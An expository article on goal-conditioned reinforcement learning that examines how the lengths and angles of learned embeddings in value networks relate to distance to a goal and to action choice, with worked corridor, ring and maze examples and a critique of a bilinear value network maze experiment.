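# Reading the geometry of learned value embeddings: vector length as distance to a goal, and alignment as choice of action

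## Values, goals and the vectors that represent them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one trained model serves many goals. For example, a robot arm can learn to push a block to any spot on a table, or a simulated ant can learn to walk to any cell of a maze. Many such agents use a neural network to predict how much reward they will collect if they pursue a given goal from their current situation. Some of these networks compute the prediction from two vectors, or lists of numbers, one representing the current situation and a candidate action, and the other representing the goal. Each vector has a length and a direction, and researchers have measured both to find out how a network organises its predictions.

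### Reward and value in a corridor

An agent stands on cell 3 in a corridor of numbered cells and can step one cell to the left or right. Its position is the *state*, s. The step it takes is the *action*, a, and the cell it has to reach, say cell 7, is the *goal*, g. After each step the agent receives a number called the *reward*, which here is −1 for every step until it arrives and 0 from then on. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a setup in which the goal stays fixed for a whole attempt and the policy takes both the goal and the current state as inputs, so a single policy can cover every goal.

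A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step of delay. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total reward finite even if the agent never stops, and it makes arriving quickly worth more than arriving slowly. In its example, the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and γ is 0.99, so arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84.

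The *goal-conditioned value* V(s,g) is the expected discounted reward from state s when the agent pursues goal g. Q(s,a,g) is the same quantity with the first action fixed. This example uses a discount factor of γ = 0.98, as *Bilinear Value Networks* (Hong, Yang and Agrawal, 2022) did for its simulated robot tasks. From cell 3 the goal is four steps away, so V = −(1 + 0.98 + 0.9604 + 0.9412), or about −3.88. Stepping right is the best first action, so its Q is also −3.88. Stepping left makes the trip six steps long, which lowers Q to −5.71. The *greedy action*, the one with the highest predicted value, is to step right. If the goal moves to cell 1, stepping right becomes a mistake, even though it still leads to the same cell.

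### From steps to values

Suppose that moves never fail and that the agent takes a shortest route of d steps. It collects −1 on each step, and discounting shrinks the later ones:

V(s,g) = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1))

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by γ raises every term by one power, so nearly everything cancels in S − γS, and what remains is 1 − γ^d. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

V(s,g) = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

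The *distance to the goal* is this d, the smallest number of steps that will get the agent there. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) inverts the formula to recover a step count from a learned value V, using d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V).

Other reward conventions change the values but not how they rank states. With a single reward of 1 on arrival, V is γ^d, the form used in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026). *GTRL* (2026) interprets this V as the probability of reaching the goal before the attempt ends, if every attempt has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, V is −d. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) traces this link between values and shortest paths to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Under all three conventions, exact values are higher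 for states nearer the goal.

The values are not evenly spaced, though. The table shows the corridor agent, with γ = 0.98, as the corridor gets longer. The last column converts a learned value that is half a unit too low back into steps.

| Steps to the goal | Value | Gap in Q between the right and the wrong direction | Steps read from a value 0.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.94 | 1.5 |
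| 10 | −9.1 | 1.62 | 10.6 |
| 100 | −43.4 | 0.26 | 104 |
| 200 | −49.1 | 0.035 | 242 |

No value can fall below −1/(1 − γ), which is −50 here, and at 100 steps the value is already most of the way there. The next hundred steps lower it by less than 6. An error in the value that hardly matters at 10 steps therefore puts the distance estimate off by about 40 steps at 200, and a slightly larger error would push the value past −50, where the logarithm is undefined. Opryshko and colleagues clip learned values just inside the limits for this reason. A larger γ helps, but the value still levels off at longer distances. With γ = 0.99 the lower limit is −100, and one extra step at a distance of 200 lowers the value about as much as it does at 100 with γ = 0.98.

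Learned values can go wrong far from the goal. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, collected near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps through simulated mazes and compared a network's values along each route with the formula. They converted both into steps because the raw values were too close together to compare by eye. The two agreed well near the goal. Beyond a certain distance, the learned values no longer rose steadily as the agent advanced, so the network sometimes ranked a later state on the route below an earlier one.

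Even without discounting, errors in learned values can send an agent the wrong way when the goal is far off. In *HIQL*, Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied a corridor with γ = 1, where V = −d and the gap in value between a right and a wrong step is the same at every distance. They assumed that the error in a learned value grows in proportion to the value itself, a trend they also saw in their experiments, and derived how often an agent comparing its two neighbouring cells would go the wrong way. If the typical error is 10% of the value, their formula gives about 8% wrong choices at a distance of 10 steps and about 44% at 100, where choosing at random would give 50%. The claim that a network "encodes distance" therefore needs a stated range, because it may well hold for 20 steps and fail for 500.

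All of these formulas also assume that the agent follows the best possible policy in a deterministic environment. If the agent takes more steps than it needs to, V reflects that longer trip. If moves sometimes fail, V averages over early and late arrivals, and converting that average into steps does not generally give the mean travel time.

### Steps and straight lines

Distance in steps is easy to confuse with distance on the map. If the agent and the goal are one unit apart on opposite sides of a thin wall, but the shortest path through a gap takes 20 steps, the distance to the goal is 20 and the correct value is about −16.6. A model that ignored the wall would predict −1.

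Unlike straight-line distance, step distance can also depend on direction. An agent that drops off a ledge, for example, may need a long detour to get back up. Step distance still satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C never takes more steps than going from A to B and then from B to C. A distance that satisfies this inequality but can depend on direction is called a *quasimetric*.

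Networks make the wall mistake in practice. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, plotted learned values over the floor of a large maze. They found that an ordinary network gave far too high a value to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but far from it by any open path. The same training method produced less of this error when they used a network with the quasimetric rules built into its architecture. They therefore attribute the error more to the architecture than to the training objective.

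Straight-line distance can still be a useful stand-in for step count. Opryshko and colleagues built a planner that strings together short hops between recorded states, and tested it with two measures of distance. On one giant maze that the original agent never solved, the planner reached a success rate of 80.9% with step counts derived from the agent's learned values, and 83.0% with the straight-line distance between body positions, which ignores walls. On another maze the value-based distances did clearly better, 78.6% against 60.2%. Presumably the straight line did so well on the first maze because the planner penalises long hops, and the two distances mostly agree over short ones. Because of this agreement, a network that tracks straight lines will look much like one that tracks steps when tested on nearby points in open space, and telling them apart requires pairs of points with a wall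 or a detour between them.

### Lengths and angles

An *embedding* is a vector that a trained network computes from an input such as a state, an action or a goal. Hong and colleagues' networks use embeddings of 16 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the action embedding is (3, 4) and the goal embedding is (2, 0).

The *norm* of a vector is its length. By Pythagoras, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the action and 2 for the goal. The *dot product* multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, giving 3×2 + 4×0 = 6. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the *cosine* of the angle between the vectors, 6/(5×2) = 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Alignment* here means this cosine, which does not depend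 on the vectors' lengths. The cosine can also serve as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent whose state is an image and whose goal is a sentence, with the cosine between the two embeddings as the reward.

Dividing the dot product by the norm of the goal embedding alone gives the *projection* of the action embedding onto the goal's direction, which here is 6/2 = 3. The projection is the length of the shadow that the action embedding casts on the goal's line. Because that line runs along the first axis, the projection of (3, 4) is its first coordinate.

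These quantities can rank actions differently. A second action with the embedding (2, 0) points exactly along the goal embedding, so its cosine is 1. Its dot product with the goal embedding is only 4, however, compared with 6 for the first action, which is longer but worse aligned. If the model's predicted value is the dot product, the greedy action is therefore the first one. Projection onto the goal embedding gives the same ranking, 3 to 2, because for a fixed goal embedding it differs from the dot product only by a constant positive factor. Doubling the goal embedding doubles both dot products but leaves the cosines and projections unchanged.

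### The two questions

Hong and colleagues built a network that computes Q(s,a,g) as the dot product of an action embedding, f(s,a), and a goal embedding, φ(s,g). They describe the first as "what happens next" and the second as "where to go next". Training only pushes the product towards the right value, and neither factor has to fit its description. So they also trained an agent in a small maze and looked at the vectors.

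Inspecting these embeddings raises two questions that apply to any model of this kind. Does an embedding's length rise or fall steadily with the number of steps to the goal? And does the best action's embedding align better with the goal embedding than the other actions' embeddings do?

For many purposes, the network's output is enough, and there is no need to examine its internal vectors. The output is already a value. Inverting the formula converts it to a distance, and comparing Q across actions identifies the greedy action. Opryshko and colleagues obtained their 80.9% result from output values alone.

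The embeddings themselves are worth examining because the argument for the design depends on what each one represents. Hong and colleagues argue that their design copes better with new goals because f describes the local effect of an action, which is the same whatever the goal. Suppose the agent has practised action A with goal A and action B with goal B, all from one state. It has then trained embeddings for action A and goal B, and it can multiply them even though it never practised that pairing. Good values on familiar pairings are consistent with this account, but a network that had fitted each pairing separately would produce them too.

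Engineers also reuse embeddings from value networks for other purposes. The HIQL agent of Park and colleagues learns its goal embedding while learning values, then uses that embedding as an input to its policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, tested this arrangement on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. The learned values correctly rose along optimal routes to the goal, so a check of those values alone would have found no fault with the network. But a policy using the value-trained embedding succeeded far less often than one using a goal embedding trained on actions, even though both received perfect intermediate goals.

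## How the form of the model decides what lengths and angles can mean

Networks turn vectors into values in several ways, and the choice determines in advance what some measurements can show. In one common design, the length of a goal embedding cannot depend on where the agent is. In another, a vector's length is defined as the predicted distance.

| Design | Value or score | What length can encode | What the angle can encode |
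|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, goal embedding independent of the state | f(s,a)·φ(g) | The general scale of values for an action or a goal | How well an action suits a goal |
| Bilinear value network | f(s,a)·φ(s,g) | Possibly distance, in the length of φ(s,g) | Distance, preference among actions, or both |
| Distance model | Minus the length of φ(s) − φ(g) | Predicted distance, by definition | Which way to move through the embedding space |
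| Contrastive critic | Often f(s,a)·φ(g), fitted to a log probability ratio | How rare a goal is in the data, among other things | Whether an action makes a goal more or less likely than chance |
| Embeddings of length 1 | A constant times the cosine | Nothing | Everything |

### Two kinds of dot product

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained models that each predict values for many goals, mostly as the dot product of a state embedding and a goal embedding. When the value also depends on the first action, the formula is f(s,a)·φ(g). One of their training methods starts from a table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It finds a low-dimensional vector for each row and each column so that their dot products roughly reproduce the table, then trains one network to predict the row vectors from states and another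 to predict the column vectors from goals. In a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than fitting the values directly.

In this design φ(g) is the same vector wherever the agent is, so its length cannot shrink as the agent approaches the goal. The action embedding does not depend on the goal. The vector for "step right from cell 3" is the same whether the goal is cell 7 or cell 1, so its length cannot be the distance to both. The length might happen to track the distance to one goal, but only the dot product can track distance for every goal.

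The coordinates need not encode anything that looks like distance. When Schaul and colleagues compressed the values of a four-room grid into vectors with three coordinates, one coordinate seemed to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two together seemed to identify the room. They also found that a few coordinates were enough for near-optimal behaviour, though the error in the values kept falling as they added more. A model can therefore rank actions well even when its embeddings have too few coordinates to represent distances accurately.

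Vector lengths can be misleading in a model with only one goal. Schaul and colleagues note that the goal embedding then reduces to a constant multiplier and the state embedding to a linear function of the value. The state embedding's length may therefore follow distance perfectly, but only because the embedding has nothing else to represent.

The bilinear value network of Hong and colleagues replaces φ(g) with φ(s,g), so the goal embedding can change as the agent moves. They argue that with a fixed φ(g), f must account for all the differences between states, which makes complex tasks hard to fit. Consider a table of values with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each goal. If the embeddings have 16 coordinates, f(s,a)·φ(g) can reproduce the table only if it has rank 16 or less, meaning that every column is a weighted sum of the same 16 columns. With φ(s,g), this limit applies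 separately at each state, to a much smaller table of actions against goals. The tables for different states are linked only by what the networks learn in common.

### One value, three factors

Any dot product can be written as

Q = |f| |φ| cos θ

where the bars stand for length and θ is the angle between the two vectors. A change in value can come from any of the three factors. Suppose the corridor agent from the earlier example walks from 10 steps away to 4 steps away, so that the best action's Q rises from −9.1 to −3.88. At the start, let |f| be 1, |φ| be 9.1 and the angle 180 degrees. One network could now shorten φ to 3.88. Another could leave φ alone and shorten f to 0.43, and a third could keep both lengths and narrow the angle to about 115 degrees. All three output the same values, but only the first would pass a test of whether |φ| falls with distance.

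All actions available in one state share the same |φ|, so only |f| cos θ affects their ranking. Between states in a bilinear value network, |φ|, |f| and cos θ can all differ.

The reward convention also sets the sign of the cosine. With −1 per step, every exact value before arrival is negative, so the angle is wider than 90 degrees even for the best action. Hong and colleagues accordingly give 90 degrees as the ideal angle in their maze, where the highest possible value is 0. Negative values also reverse the effect of length. If two action embeddings of lengths 1 and 3 are both at 120 degrees to a goal embedding of length 4, their values are −2 and −6, so the action with the shorter embedding has the higher value. With a single reward of 1 on arrival, all values would be positive, and at equal angles the longer embedding would give the higher value.

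### Scores that are probability ratios

A contrastive critic learns by comparison. Training raises its score when the candidate goal is a state that the agent really reached later in the same recording, and lowers it when the candidate is a random state from the data. In the simplest version, the ideal score is

log [p(g | s,a) / p(g)]

Here p(g | s,a) is how often g appears after the agent takes action a in state s, and p(g) is how often it appears in random draws. If g makes up 4% of the futures and 1% of the random draws, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. In *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026) classify contrastive reinforcement learning as a method of this kind, in which the inner product (dot product) represents a ratio of probability densities.

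This changes the meaning of a right angle. It gives a score of 0, which means the action makes the goal neither more nor less likely than chance. A narrower angle therefore means the goal is more likely than chance, not that it is close. Length can reflect how common a goal is in the data, since dividing by a small p(g) allows rare goals to reach high scores. Even the zero point is not always reliable, because versions that rank several candidate goals against each other determine the score only up to a term that depends on s and a.

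The score can still encode distance. Suppose training picks a future state k steps ahead with probability proportional to γ^k, and the recorded agent always takes d steps from s to g. Then g is γ^d times as likely to turn up in futures starting from s as in futures starting from g. Each extra step lowers the logarithm of this ratio by log(1/γ), about 0.02 when γ is 0.98. This decline stays steady as distance grows, whereas ordinary discounted values level off. But the score reflects the steps the recorded agent actually took, including any wandering.

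### When length carries nothing

Some models divide each embedding by its length, which leaves unit vectors. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle θ between them, so all the information is in the angle. The distance between them adds no information, since its square is always 2 − 2 cos θ.

To produce values below −1 or above 1, the model has to multiply the cosine by a constant. In the corridor with γ = 0.98, a constant of 50 covers the whole range of values. Four steps from the goal, the correct step must then be at 94.5 degrees to the goal embedding and the wrong step at 96.6 degrees. This gap of about two degrees is the full difference between the right and wrong step, though it looks very small on a plot. How large the gap should be depends on the constant.

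### When length is distance by design

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, embed states and goals with the same network and define the value as

V(s,g) = −|φ(s) − φ(g)|

The name refers to Hilbert spaces, which are vector spaces with a dot product that defines lengths and angles. The experiments used ordinary Euclidean space, with 32 coordinates for goal-reaching tasks. For each recorded move from s to s′ and a sampled goal, training compares the current prediction with a new estimate, which is −1 plus the discounted prediction from s′, and adjusts the embeddings to reduce the gap. It gives more weight to gaps where the new estimate is higher, which pulls predictions towards the best outcomes in the data.

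In this design the embedding distance is the negative of the value, even before training, so their agreement is not a discovery. Comparing the embedding distance with true step counts tests how accurate the fit is, but comparing the output values with those counts would test the same thing.

Park and colleagues ran this kind of check on a large ant maze. They had no true distances, so they used a separately trained value network as the reference. Agents whose embeddings matched it more closely generally reached goals more often. This is useful evidence about performance but weaker evidence about distance, because both networks learned from the same recordings with the same kind of training and may share their errors.

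Discounting also distorts the embedding's geometry. For three consecutive cells in a straight corridor, each neighbouring pair should be 1 apart and the outer two should be 2 apart, but with γ = 0.98 the discounted distance between the outer two is 1.98. A triangle with sides 1, 1 and 1.98 has an angle of about 164 degrees at the middle cell, so a perfectly trained embedding turns the straight corridor into a curve. Park and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe their objective as finding the best discounted approximation. Schaul and colleagues had already tried a formula that avoids it. With a reward of 1 on arrival, they set the value to γ raised to the power of the embedding distance, so that distance can equal the undiscounted number of steps.

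A model can compute value as a negative distance without giving each state a fixed position. Hong and colleagues tested a version of their network that computes Q as −|f(s,a) − φ(s,g)|. Both vectors depend on the current state, so the network has no single point for each state and no fixed distances between states. This version learned about as well as the dot-product version, after a slightly slower start, although it can only represent values of one sign. The Hilbert representation is limited because it must give every state one position that serves for all goals.

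### Distances that do not fit in Euclidean space

In a ring of four states, A, B, C and D, each move leads to a neighbour, so neighbours are 1 step apart and opposite states are 2 steps apart. A square with sides of 1 matches the distances between neighbours, but its diagonals are √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2.

Adding more dimensions does not help. B is 1 step from A and 1 step from C, and A and C are 2 steps apart, so in Euclidean space B must be the midpoint of the line from A to C. The same argument puts D at that midpoint, so B and D coincide, although they should be 2 apart. Discounting at γ = 0.98 does not fix this, because it shortens the distances from A to C and from B to D only to 1.98, and the two diagonals of a four-sided figure with sides of 1 cannot both exceed √2.

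A network can only approximate these distances. Among squares, the one with the smallest total squared error has sides of 1.21 and diagonals of 1.71, so neighbours, which are 1 step apart, look 21% too far apart, and opposite states, which are 2 steps apart, look 15% too close. Mazes often contain larger rings, such as a corridor that loops around a block. A T-junction cannot be represented exactly either. If its three arms each end 1 step from the junction, the junction must be the midpoint between every pair of ends, which forces two of the ends onto the same point even though they are 2 steps apart.

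Euclidean length causes the problem, because other ways of measuring distance can represent the ring exactly. If distance is the horizontal difference plus the vertical difference, as for a taxi in a city grid, opposite corners of the unit square are 2 apart. But no dot product produces that distance, so a model that uses it loses the usual definition of an angle.

A dot-product model can also represent the ring exactly, with only three coordinates. If the four states are placed at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a state at (x, y) can have the embedding (x, y, 1), and a goal at (x, y) can have the embedding (x, y, −1). The dot product is then 0 if the state is the goal, −1 for a neighbour and −2 for the opposite state, which are the correct undiscounted values. Every embedding has length √2, so measuring lengths alone would reveal nothing about distance. The distance is encoded entirely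 in the angle between the state and goal embeddings, which is 90, 120 or 180 degrees.

These distortions matter because the Hilbert method also uses direction to choose actions. Its policy receives the unit vector from φ(s) to φ(g), and the proof that following this vector is optimal requires embedding errors below a quarter of a step. In a distorted embedding, the straight line to the goal may not correspond to any route. Park and colleagues therefore added a planner that finds a recorded state roughly halfway to the goal, then another halfway to that state, and directs the policy toward the nearest one. On one very large ant maze, success rose from 21.2% to 59.2%. On two kitchen tasks with a robot arm, success fell by about 4 points, so the planner seems to help mainly on long routes.

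### One-way passages

Suppose an agent can drop off a ledge in 1 step but needs 9 steps to climb back. The length of φ(s) − φ(g) is the same in both directions, so a symmetric model gives both trips the same distance.

The training determines which number the symmetric model settles on. Steccanella and Jonsson (2023), in *Asymmetric Norms to Approximate the Minimum Action Distance*, train embeddings to reproduce the step distance, which they call the minimum action distance. If an agent takes 12 steps between two states in a recording, this distance is at most 12. Their method fits embedding distances to the recorded step counts and adds a penalty if two consecutive states end up more than 1 apart. At the ledge, the recorded drop limits the distance to 1, and symmetry applies the same limit to the climb. In their asymmetric test environment, the symmetric model settled on the shorter of the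 two distances, and plans based on it got worse.

The Hilbert objective should also lean toward the shorter distance, since it favours higher estimates. With the weighting that Park and colleagues used in their error check, and with fixed targets of −1 and −9 in equal numbers, the best single value is −1.8. The climb would then look a fifth of its true length. Park and colleagues expect trouble in strongly asymmetric environments, such as those where gravity plays a large part, and suggest replacing the symmetric distance with a quasimetric.

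One way to do this is to use an asymmetric norm, a measure of length that can differ between a vector and its reverse. Steccanella and Jonsson use a Wide Norm, which weights the positive and negative parts of φ(s) − φ(g) separately. If the top of the ledge is at height 1 and the bottom at height 0, the drop gives a positive difference and the climb a negative one. With a weight of 1 on the positive part and 9 on the negative part, the distance is 1 for the drop and 9 for the climb. In their tests, this model learned the asymmetric distances correctly and did about as well as the symmetric model in symmetric environments. These tests were a few simple simulations, only one of them asymmetric, but the results are consistent with the geometry.

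In principle, an asymmetric norm can represent any finite set of step distances. Each state gets a vector with one coordinate for every state in the environment, which stores the number of steps needed to get there. Subtracting the goal's vector from the current state's vector and taking the largest entry gives the distance to the goal, because the goal's entry equals that distance and the triangle inequality ensures that no other entry exceeds it. For the ledge, the top is (0, 1) and the bottom is (9, 0), which gives 1 on the way down and 9 on the way up. Quasimetric networks build the triangle inequality into a learned function with far fewer coordinates. Their distances can be right in both directions, but they do not come from a dot product, so the cosine between two embeddings has no guaranteed connection to the distance.

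### Time as a projection

Boock and colleagues try to keep the dot product and still allow for direction. Their target is the expected hitting time, the average number of steps that a given policy takes to reach the goal for the first time. It equals the distance to the goal only if the policy always takes a shortest route. They prove that, under certain conditions, the hitting time is

H(s,g) = (φ(g) − φ(s))·ω(g)

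where ω(g) is a vector that belongs to the goal. The time is thus the projection of the displacement onto the goal's own axis, multiplied by the length of ω(g). Since each goal has its own axis, the trip there and the trip back can take different times. With the ledge at heights 1 and 0, an ω of −1 for the bottom and 9 for the top gives the right answers.

The conditions follow from a simple fact. Away from the goal, the hitting time is 1 plus the average hitting time from the next state. Suppose that one fixed matrix K turns φ(s) into the average embedding of the next state, wherever the agent is. Substituting the formula into that fact gives

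(Kφ(s) − φ(s))·ω(g) = 1

for every state except the goal. The formula is exact if some ω(g) satisfies all these equations at once, and otherwise it is not. Take an agent that always steps right along a corridor, with φ(s) = (s, 1). Each step adds (1, 0) to the embedding, so ω = (1, 0) works, and the time from cell 3 to cell 7 is (4, 0)·(1, 0) = 4.

The strength of the theorem's assumptions depends on the number of coordinates. With one coordinate per state, a suitable K and ω(g) always exist in a finite environment, as long as the hitting times are finite. With a few dozen coordinates and a simulated robot, linear prediction of the next embedding is a strong assumption. Boock and colleagues list the existence of ω(g) in nonlinear environments as an open question. Under further assumptions, they also prove that the error in the hitting time is at most proportional to the one-step prediction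 error divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ approaches 1 when the agent takes a long time to reach the goal. If ρ is 0.99, the one-step error can grow a hundredfold.

A second theorem limits how much two embeddings can differ. If both satisfy the formula for a policy that can reach every goal, and the goal vectors together register every displacement clearly enough, then a single invertible linear map turns all the displacements of the first embedding into those of the second. This fixes neither lengths nor angles, because a linear map can stretch one axis without changing the others.

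The algorithm that Boock and colleagues built on this theory, Isomorphic Embedding Learning, departs from it in two ways. It learns ω(g) with a contrastive objective that gives each goal a distinct vector, without solving the equations above. And for planning it replaces the projection with a smoother score,

|φ(g) − φ(s)| × exp(β(1 − cos ξ))

where ξ is the angle between the displacement and ω(g). With β = 0 this is the Hilbert distance. Their asymmetric experiments used β = 0.1, which means that the second factor can only range from 1 to about 1.22. The estimated costs of going there and coming back can therefore differ by at most 22%, far too little for a ledge with a ratio of 9 to 1.

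Planning with this mild asymmetry still helped on four of six tasks and slightly hurt on two. On the very large ant maze where the Hilbert planner had raised success to 59.2%, the new method scored 79.0, compared with 62.5 when it used symmetric distances. The comparison with the Hilbert method is less certain, because when Boock and colleagues reran its planner on this maze, it scored only 39.8. An ant can usually walk back the way it came, so these results support a directional penalty in planning more than they test the theory on one-way routes.

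### One goal at a time

When the goal is fixed, these geometric limits do not apply to the length of φ(s,g) in a bilinear value network, because the states do not have to share one map. For a single goal, |φ(s,g)| is a number attached to each state, and it can take any non-negative value. Around the ring, the lengths can be 0, 1, 2 and 1. On the ledge, the length can be 1 at the top when the goal is the bottom, and 9 at the bottom when the goal is the top.

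The same freedom means that the lengths for one goal do not constrain the lengths for another. Suppose |φ(s,g)| is 5 from the door to the table and 3 from the table to the window. If these were distances on a common map, the window could be at most 8 from the door. In a bilinear value network, the length for that trip could be 20, and the lengths need not relate to distance at all. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether lengths follow distance in a trained network, and a plot for a single goal can show this only for that goal.

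## The maze experiment with bilinear value networks

Hong and colleagues drew such a plot for one maze and one goal to see whether f and φ play their intended roles. They reported that the goal embedding φ(s,g) tended to be shorter near the goal, and that the action the agent's policy chose aligned with φ better than a random action did. The first pattern is a real observation about the network, though the plot is a poor way to measure it. The second follows almost automatically from how they trained the agent.

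### The maze and the agent

The agent moves through a two-dimensional, U-shaped maze. Its state and goal are each a pair of coordinates, and an action is also two numbers. The reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance from the agent to the goal, rather than the −1 used in the earlier corridor, so an agent 3 units away receives −3.

There are infinitely many possible actions, each a pair of numbers, so the agent cannot check them all to find the best one. Hong and colleagues handled this with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that trains two networks. The *critic*, which in this experiment is the bilinear value network, predicts Q(s,a,g). The *actor* is the policy, which takes a state and a goal and outputs a single action. For each recorded move from s to s′, training pushes the critic's prediction towards the reward plus γ times its prediction at s′. Training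 also adjusts the actor to output actions for which the critic predicts higher values, without using the rewards directly.

The experiment combined DDPG with hindsight experience replay, which replaces the original goal in some recorded moves with a state the agent later reached. The critic can then learn about many goals, even from failed attempts.

After training, Hong and colleagues fixed one goal and laid a dense grid of states over the maze. At each state they computed two vectors of 16 numbers, φ(s,g) and f(s,a*), where a* is the action the actor outputs, which they call the optimal action. For comparison, they computed f for a random action.

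### From 16 numbers to an arrow

To draw φ on a page, they reduced its 16 numbers to two with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each vector's coordinates along the first two directions define an arrow on the page.

They did not project f in the same way, on the grounds that f and φ belong to different vector spaces. Instead, they measured the angle between f and φ and drew f by turning the φ arrow through that angle.

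The drawing therefore shows nothing about f except its angle to φ. The f arrow is a rotated copy of the φ arrow, so its length is always that of φ and doesn't show |f|. The side of φ on which the f arrow is drawn is a matter of convention, because the angle between two vectors doesn't specify a side. For example, if the embeddings of two actions are at 100 and 120 degrees to φ and both arrows are rotated the same way, the arrows are 20 degrees apart on the page, but the angle between the embeddings could be anything from 20 to 140 degrees.

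### Shorter vectors near the goal

Hong and colleagues describe "an overall trend" of φ shrinking as the agent approaches the goal, and take it as evidence that φ captures proximity to the goal. They also mapped the predicted values Q(s,a*,g) over the maze alongside the arrows, and these values fall as the agent gets farther from the goal.

Part of the trend in length follows from the trend in values. Since a cosine is never below −1, Q cannot be below −|f| |φ|. If |f| is about 1, a value of −20 requires a goal embedding with a length of at least about 20. Any bilinear network with accurate values and action embeddings of similar lengths must therefore have long goal embeddings far from the goal.

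Near the goal, however, φ does not have to be short, because a change in angle alone can produce the change in value, as in the corridor example. The shortening there is therefore the more informative half of the finding, because it suggests that in this network, length accounts for at least part of the change in value.

The strength of the trend is unknown. Hong and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and do not report whether the trend recurs when training starts from different random seeds, though they ran five seeds for their robot experiments and plotted 95% confidence intervals. Their word "overall" implies exceptions, but a reader cannot tell whether these are scattered at random or concentrated in one part of the maze, such as the far side of the wall.

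### Which distance the length follows

The location of the exceptions matters because straight-line distance and path length can differ in a U-shaped maze. A simplified version of such a maze has two arms 4 units long, a base 2 units long and a wall filling the space between the arms. The agent moves one unit at a time, the goal is at the top of one arm, and γ is 0.98. The reward for each step is minus the straight-line distance to the goal from the cell the agent is leaving.

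| Where the agent is | Straight-line distance | Steps to the goal | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway up the goal's arm | 2.0 | 2 | −3.0 |
| Bottom of the goal's arm | 4.0 | 4 | −9.8 |
| Bottom of the other arm | 4.5 | 6 | −17.9 |
| Top of the other arm | 2.0 | 10 | −26.8 |

All three quantities change together over the first three rows. The exception is the top of the other arm, which is as close to the goal in a straight line as the first position but five times as far in steps. Its value is the lowest of the four because it adds up the distances along the whole detour. The detour is still worthwhile, because an agent that stayed put would receive −2 at every step for ever, for a value of −100.

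|φ| would thus show an overall trend in most of this maze whether it followed straight-line distance or the number of steps. Hong and colleagues write only of "the distance" between the state and the goal. |φ| could plausibly follow straight-line distance, because the reward supplies exactly that quantity at every training step. It may instead follow the size of the value, which puts the four positions in the same order as the step count but spaces them differently. From the first row to the last, the step count grows fivefold and the value ninefold.

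The reward may also make the trend in length more likely than it would be in other tasks. A longer φ enlarges both the Q-values in a state and the gaps between them. In a straight corridor with this reward and γ = 0.98, the gap between a right and a wrong step grows with distance from the goal, from 2.9 at one step to 18.7 at 10 steps and 85 at 100 steps. A φ that lengthens with distance therefore suits both the values and the gaps.

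With the more common reward of −1 per step, the values still grow in magnitude with distance, but the gap between the values of different actions shrinks, as the earlier corridor table shows. If φ lengthened with distance under this reward, the action embeddings would have to differ less and less along φ to compensate. The network could learn such embeddings, but the maze result gives little reason to expect φ to lengthen with distance under this reward.

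### The right angle

Hong and colleagues conclude from their ideal angle of 90 degrees that f for the optimal action will be orthogonal to φ.

This is correct only at the goal. Zero is the highest value in the maze, but every action available away from the goal has a negative value, so the angle must be wider than 90 degrees. For example, if the best action has a value of −2, |f| is 1 and |φ| is 4, the cosine is −2/(1×4) = −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees. An action with a value of −3 and the same |f| would be at about 139 degrees.

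If the optimal action were at right angles to φ everywhere, its predicted value would be 0 at every position, whatever the length of φ. The observations about length and angle fit together only if the angle is wider than 90 degrees at positions away from the goal.

The angles in the trained network may still have looked like right angles. With |φ| = 40 instead of 4, the two actions in the example would be at 92.9 and 94.3 degrees, which are hard to tell from 90 on a small drawing. The correct prediction is that every angle away from the goal exceeds 90 degrees and that, among actions with equally long embeddings, the best is the one closest to 90. An angle of 90 degrees or less away from the goal means that the critic's value is too high, so the angles provide a simple check on the critic. This check is unreliable very close to the goal. If φ is almost zero there, a tiny error in one coordinate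 can greatly change its direction, and a zero vector has no direction.

### An optimal action according to the critic

The finding about alignment has a more basic problem, because the "optimal" action comes from an actor trained to maximise the critic's Q. For a given state and goal, that means finding an action with a larger |f| cos θ. The plot then compares cos θ for that action with cos θ for a random one, so a higher cosine for the actor's choice is roughly what the training optimised.

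The same result would appear if the critic were wrong about the maze. If a critic ignored the wall and assigned the highest value to moves straight towards the goal, the actor would learn to steer into the wall, and f for that action would still align better with φ than f for a random action. Even a critic with random weights would produce this result if an actor were trained against it.

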